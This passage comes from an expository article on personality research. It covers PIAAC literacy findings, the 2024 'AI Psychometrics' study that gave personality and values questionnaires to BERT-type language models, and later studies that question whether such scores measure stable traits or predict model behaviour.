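These are averages across OECD countries. Six points is about a ninth of a standard deviation in literacy, and is small compared with the 98-point gap between the least and most educated groups in Germany. Correcting for measurement error would not change the result much. If the openness scale had a reliability of 0.60, the 6 points would become roughly 8.

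Conscientiousness was associated with lower literacy in 11 countries and higher literacy in six, while extraversion was associated with lower literacy in 16. CDI's *OECD report on the skills that matter for adulthood* (2025) mentions that extraversion and emotional stability are positively associated with employment and job satisfaction.

Averages for whole dimensions also hide differences between facets. In the countries that used the 30-item version, people with more intellectual curiosity and more feeling for art and beauty had somewhat higher literacy, but people who rated themselves as more imaginative had lower literacy. All three are facets of openness, so a three-item openness score that adds them together combines positive and negative associations with literacy. Rammstedt, Vogel, Roth and Lechner address this problem in a cross-national analysis of personality facets and cognitive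 ability, which GESIS lists as forthcoming in the journal *Intelligence* in 2026.

These figures don't show that openness makes people better readers. The OECD found that open people read more often, which may improve their reading. But people who read easily may also come to enjoy ideas and describe themselves as curious, and a stimulating childhood could produce both openness and literacy. Adjusting for parents' education only partly accounts for such differences in childhood. Adjusting for a person's own education weakens the association between openness and literacy, but it remains in most countries. The OECD takes this as a sign that such traits directly support cognitive development, but a survey at one point in time can't establish that.

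A study by Dahmann and Anger (2014), cited by the OECD, provides better evidence that schooling can change personality. It examined a reform that shortened the academic school track in Germany by a year. German states introduced the reform at different times, so the researchers could compare students who had otherwise similar schooling. On average, the shorter track made students more extraverted and less emotionally stable. At least some of the association between personality and education in PIAAC could therefore reflect an effect of education on personality.

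## A demonstration on language models: the AI Psychometrics paper

At the start of 2024, Rammstedt and four co-authors published *AI Psychometrics*, in which they gave questionnaires on personality, values and beliefs to several large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text. Max Pellert was the first author, followed by Clemens Lechner, Claudia Wagner, Rammstedt and Markus Strohmaier.

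Pellert and colleagues argued that the text used to train language models carries traces of the personalities, values and prejudices of the countless people who wrote it. A model may pick these up and reproduce them when, for example, a company uses it to sort job applications. Psychological questionnaires also consist of language, so the researchers proposed using them to reveal such traces. Earlier attempts to apply psychological tests to machines had mostly concerned intelligence. In 1964, for instance, Thomas Evans described a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test. Pellert and colleagues instead used questionnaires with no right answers, and called the field "AI psychometrics".

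### Links to Rammstedt's earlier work

Lechner had worked with Rammstedt for years, on short personality scales and on who drops out of literacy surveys. Both had also worked with Strohmaier on *Building connections* (Génois, Zens and colleagues, 2019), a study of who talks to whom at scientific conferences. Professors in the study made fewer contacts than other participants, perhaps because they already had the connections that younger researchers were still trying to make. *Combining sensors and surveys to study social contexts* (2022), a later data paper that Lechner and Strohmaier co-wrote, covers four conferences and adds Big Five scores to the records of face-to-face contact.

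There is also a direct link through the material, because the German-language models answered Rammstedt's 1997 translation of the BFI.

The idw press release, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values*, lists Rammstedt's Mannheim chair, Strohmaier's chair and the GESIS department for computational social science as the units behind the study. It quotes only Pellert and Lechner. None of this shows which parts of the paper Rammstedt worked on, so the paper's claims are best credited to all five authors.

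### From a questionnaire item to a score

Pellert and colleagues considered three ways to get something like a person's questionnaire answer from a language model: have it fill in a blank, continue a text, or judge how well each answer option fits the item. They chose the third, which computer scientists call zero-shot classification because nobody has trained the model on that set of labels.

The technique relies on models that have learned to compare two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. From the premise "a man is playing the guitar", the hypothesis "a man is making music" follows, and the model should give it a high probability of entailment. In the questionnaire version, the item is the premise and each answer option in turn is the hypothesis. The result is one probability per option. The probabilities below are invented, for two conscientiousness items:

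| Answer option | Value | "does a thorough job" | "tends to be lazy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| disagree strongly | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| disagree a little | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| neither agree nor disagree | 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| agree a little | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| agree strongly | 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives the item scores:

thorough: 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.30 = 3.80

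lazy: 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.40

The second item is reverse-keyed, so it counts as 6 − 2.40 = 3.60, and the average of the two is 3.70.

The weighting in this example is an assumption. Pellert and colleagues write that they combine responses by the inventories' standard scoring rules, but those rules are for people, who give one answer per item. Using the most probable option instead would change the two answers to 4 and 2, and the score to 4.0. However, Pellert and colleagues describe low scores on one questionnaire as higher probabilities at the lower end of the scale, which is consistent with a weighted average.

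Two practical advantages of the method are that the same model and item always produce the same numbers, and that the order of the options cannot matter because the model processes them one at a time. Oddly, though, "does a thorough job" does not strictly entail any of the five answers, so the probabilities have to come from looser associations in the model. The main question about the method is whether these associations count as a trait.

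### Why the authors left out GPT models

"AI Psychometrics" leaves out ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4 for two reasons. First, these models generate text, so their answers can vary from one run to the next and depend on the order of examples in the input. Second, they were accessible only through OpenAI's servers. The company could change a model or clean up its answers without telling anyone, so other researchers could not be sure of testing the same version.

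Instead, the authors used models that anyone could download and keep unchanged. Most followed the design of BERT, an earlier system for analysing text rather than holding a conversation. One exception was BART, which combines elements of BERT and GPT. This was a good choice for replication, but the results describe a type of system very different from the chatbots most people now use.

### What the models scored

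On the English BFI, the six models had surprisingly similar profiles, high in agreeableness and extraversion and low in neuroticism. The main exceptions were DistilRoBERTa, with higher openness, and DistilBART, with lower conscientiousness. The three models tested on the German version differed more. Two scored high on openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, while the third, a version of DeBERTa, scored high only on conscientiousness. The same model scored higher on openness, extraversion and agreeableness when tested in English. Pellert and colleagues note that the translation of the items or differences between the English and German training texts could explain such a gap.

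They also gave the models a questionnaire for four "dark" traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most scores were between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, in the normal human range, though DistilRoBERTa and BART scored high on narcissism.

The values questionnaire has 57 short portraits, such as one of a person who finds new ideas and creativity important, and respondents rate how similar they are to each. Its "he" and "she" versions differ only in their pronouns, so any difference between a model's scores on the two must come from the pronouns. Pellert and colleagues describe the differences as mostly small. The largest was in DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement with male pronouns.

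The idw press release goes further. It reports that the researchers confirmed that some models reproduce gender prejudices, with achievement emphasised for men while "security" and "tradition" dominate for women. The paper's account of the results does not mention security or tradition. Even the achievement gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much a harmless rewording, such as replacing "important to her" with "something she cares about", changes the score.

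On a questionnaire about morality, the models' answers gave more weight to authority, loyalty and purity, which conservatives tend to stress, than those of politically moderate Americans. On one about gender, their answers emphasised how similar people of the same sex are and tended to disagree with statements such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid".

Some of these results may only reflect how the models use rating scales. The values questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so a model that tended to choose low ratings on any scale would score low on most of its ten values, as most models did. Similarly, a model that gave much the same answer to every moral statement could look conservative without any political leaning, because American conservatives rate the five moral foundations more equally than moderates, who rate care and fairness above the other three.

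The Big Five results are harder to dismiss in this way. The BFI's extraversion and neuroticism scales each have five items that describe the high end of the trait and three that describe the low end, so a model that answered 4 to everything would score 3.25 on both. Models that scored high on one and low on the other must have responded to something in the statements, even if only to how pleasant they sounded.

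### The authors' own reservations

Pellert and colleagues use "traits" and "behaviour" metaphorically and warn against treating "mere prediction machines" as people. They call for continued work on reliability and validity, and offer only partial evidence of their own. In the examples they examined, the models did not assign high probabilities to both ends of the scale at once, even though nobody had told them that "agree a little" comes between "neither" and "agree strongly". This rules out one gross kind of inconsistency, but it would not reveal a model that gives the same sensible-looking distribution to every item.

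They also acknowledge that research has not yet established how a model's scores relate to its behavior in use. This is a large gap in an argument that begins with harm to job applicants, and the press release's title, with its "hidden morals and values", does not reflect it.

The 2014 quality standards from Rammstedt's working group require evidence from the population being tested, so decades of data on people do not meet this requirement for language models. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) credit the 2024 paper with helping to develop new ways of measuring such characteristics. But they judge that studies which only administer scales and report scores have "limited scientific value". Most of the evidence on validity has come from other researchers.

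### Agreement with opposite statements

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to chat versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured bias as the average score on ordinary items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after reversal. This should be near zero, as it was for people. Ben, the respondent who answers 4 to everything, would have a bias of 2. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of the human respondents', and the other two models reached about 1.5. They often agreed with statements that they were extraverted and also with statements that they were introverted.

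Sühr and colleagues suspected that this came from training chat models on human feedback, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. BERT-type models don't go through this training, so if that explanation is right, the objection would not apply to the 2024 paper.

Later evidence makes this escape less secure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk. They use the same logic as the correction for acquiescence in people. Take each model's average answer to the ordinary items and its average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal, and correlate the two across models. If models differ mainly in a trait, the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in how they use the scale, it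 is positive. Under their model, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

share of bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models, so the share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the Big Five, the shares ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

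The bias was smaller in the most capable commercial models but did not disappear. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a trained habit of pleasing the user does not explain it well. The bias also persisted when Meyer and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly instead of the generated text, which is relevant here because the 2024 method also uses probabilities. These findings are a strong reason to be suspicious of the 2024 scores, but they are not a test of them, because all 56 models were instruction-trained and none was a BERT-type classifier.

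Meyer and colleagues also showed how misleading reliability coefficients can be. Among 29 scales and tasks, those with few or no reverse-keyed items looked highly reliable, with coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96. When the items were balanced, the models' consistency fell to about zero. Rammstedt's insistence on reverse-keyed items in very short scales therefore matters even more for models than for people.

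### Whether the human dimensions reappear

People's answers to a Big Five inventory fall into five groups. To test whether a model's answers do too, researchers need many respondents, which they usually create by having a chat model play different characters. Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to 100 such personas. None of the three models they tested clearly reproduced the five groups. The usual reliability coefficients were still high, at 0.90 or more for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people.

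In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) had 310 GPT-4 personas rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. This repeated a 2004 study behind HEXACO, a six-dimension alternative to the Big Five. In the six-factor solution, only three dimensions were coherent and resembled human ones. Mercer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which de Winter and colleagues gave Rammstedt's BFI-10 to 2,000 personas. The results were close to human data, but a second set of personas produced different correlations between the traits.

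Other researchers are more optimistic. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports better evidence of validity for larger, instruction-trained models, and *MindShift* (2025) concludes that the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, is valid for such models. In *MindShift*, scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time when the prompt described a character with more or less of a trait. This is good evidence that large chat models understand the items and can play a character, but weaker evidence that a model has a stable trait when nobody has assigned it one.

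All of this work concerns chat models, and the studies with personas have little bearing on the 2024 paper, which used no personas. But the paper has no equivalent evidence of its own, because six models are far too few to show that the items form five dimensions.

With enough models, researchers can treat each one as a single respondent instead of using personas. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. A single component accounted for 47% of the variation in scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly how socially desirable its answers are. The researchers tentatively attribute this component to chatbot training, so it may have no counterpart in BERT-type models.

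*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) starts instead from items written for language models. It also found five factors, including verbosity and guardedness, but none correlated reliably with a BFI trait.

### Scores and behaviour

Strohmaier, the last author of the 2024 paper, later helped test the assumption it had left open. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then set them related tasks. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, and the racism task was to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a large American city.

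Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. One possible reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers a chatbot's safety training while a request for a reference letter does not. The exact correlations are uncertain with so few models, but there was no sign of the positive relationship that would make the questionnaires useful. Sexism and racism scores were positively correlated with each other, as theory predicts, but the correlation of 0.53 is not clearly different from zero in a sample of 13.

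Many answers also changed when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options. One model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The researchers cite a 2007 study by Rammstedt and Krebs as evidence that people barely react to this change. The entailment method avoids the problem of order but not the problem of behaviour, because BERT-type models are also used for tasks, such as sorting texts, that are nothing like a questionnaire.

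### The closest test of the entailment method

In *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models* (2025), Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues adopted the 2024 paper's approach and tested it on 88 models, most of them BERT-type. They measured anxiety, depression and "sense of coherence", a feeling that life is understandable and manageable.

Reuben and colleagues found that raw entailment scores depend mostly on how common the words are. For the premise "People whom I counted on failed me" and the hypothesis "It frequently happened to me", a high score may mean only that "failed" and "frequently" are common words. They therefore compared each score with those for alternative wordings, including opposites such as "helped". If "frequently" scores 0.60 with both "failed" and "helped", that score contains no information about pessimism. Scores taken directly from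 the probabilities, as the workflow in the 2024 paper suggests, could partly reflect how common phrases like "agree a little" are.

After this correction the results looked much more like human ones. Reliability coefficients ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, and anxiety and depression correlated at 0.77. However, the anxiety and depression questionnaires list only symptoms, so the warning from Meyer and colleagues about scales without reverse-keyed items applies. The comparison with opposite words should still remove some of the bias.

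An experiment by Reuben and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained seven models further on 200 gloomy sentences, and the models' depression scores rose from −0.37 to 0.30 on a standardised scale. Training on hateful text produced a smaller rise, from −0.68 to −0.31, which was not statistically significant. The scores evidently depend on the text a model is trained on, as Pellert and colleagues had assumed. With only seven models, it is hard to tell whether the scores respond to depressive text in particular or to unpleasant text in general.

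The sentence-comparison training that the method requires also lowered anxiety and depression scores. Scores therefore reflect both the language model and this extra training, so two research teams could get different profiles from the same base model. Reuben and colleagues leave the Big Five to future work, so they have not tested whether their corrected procedure would produce the same profiles on Rammstedt's German BFI.
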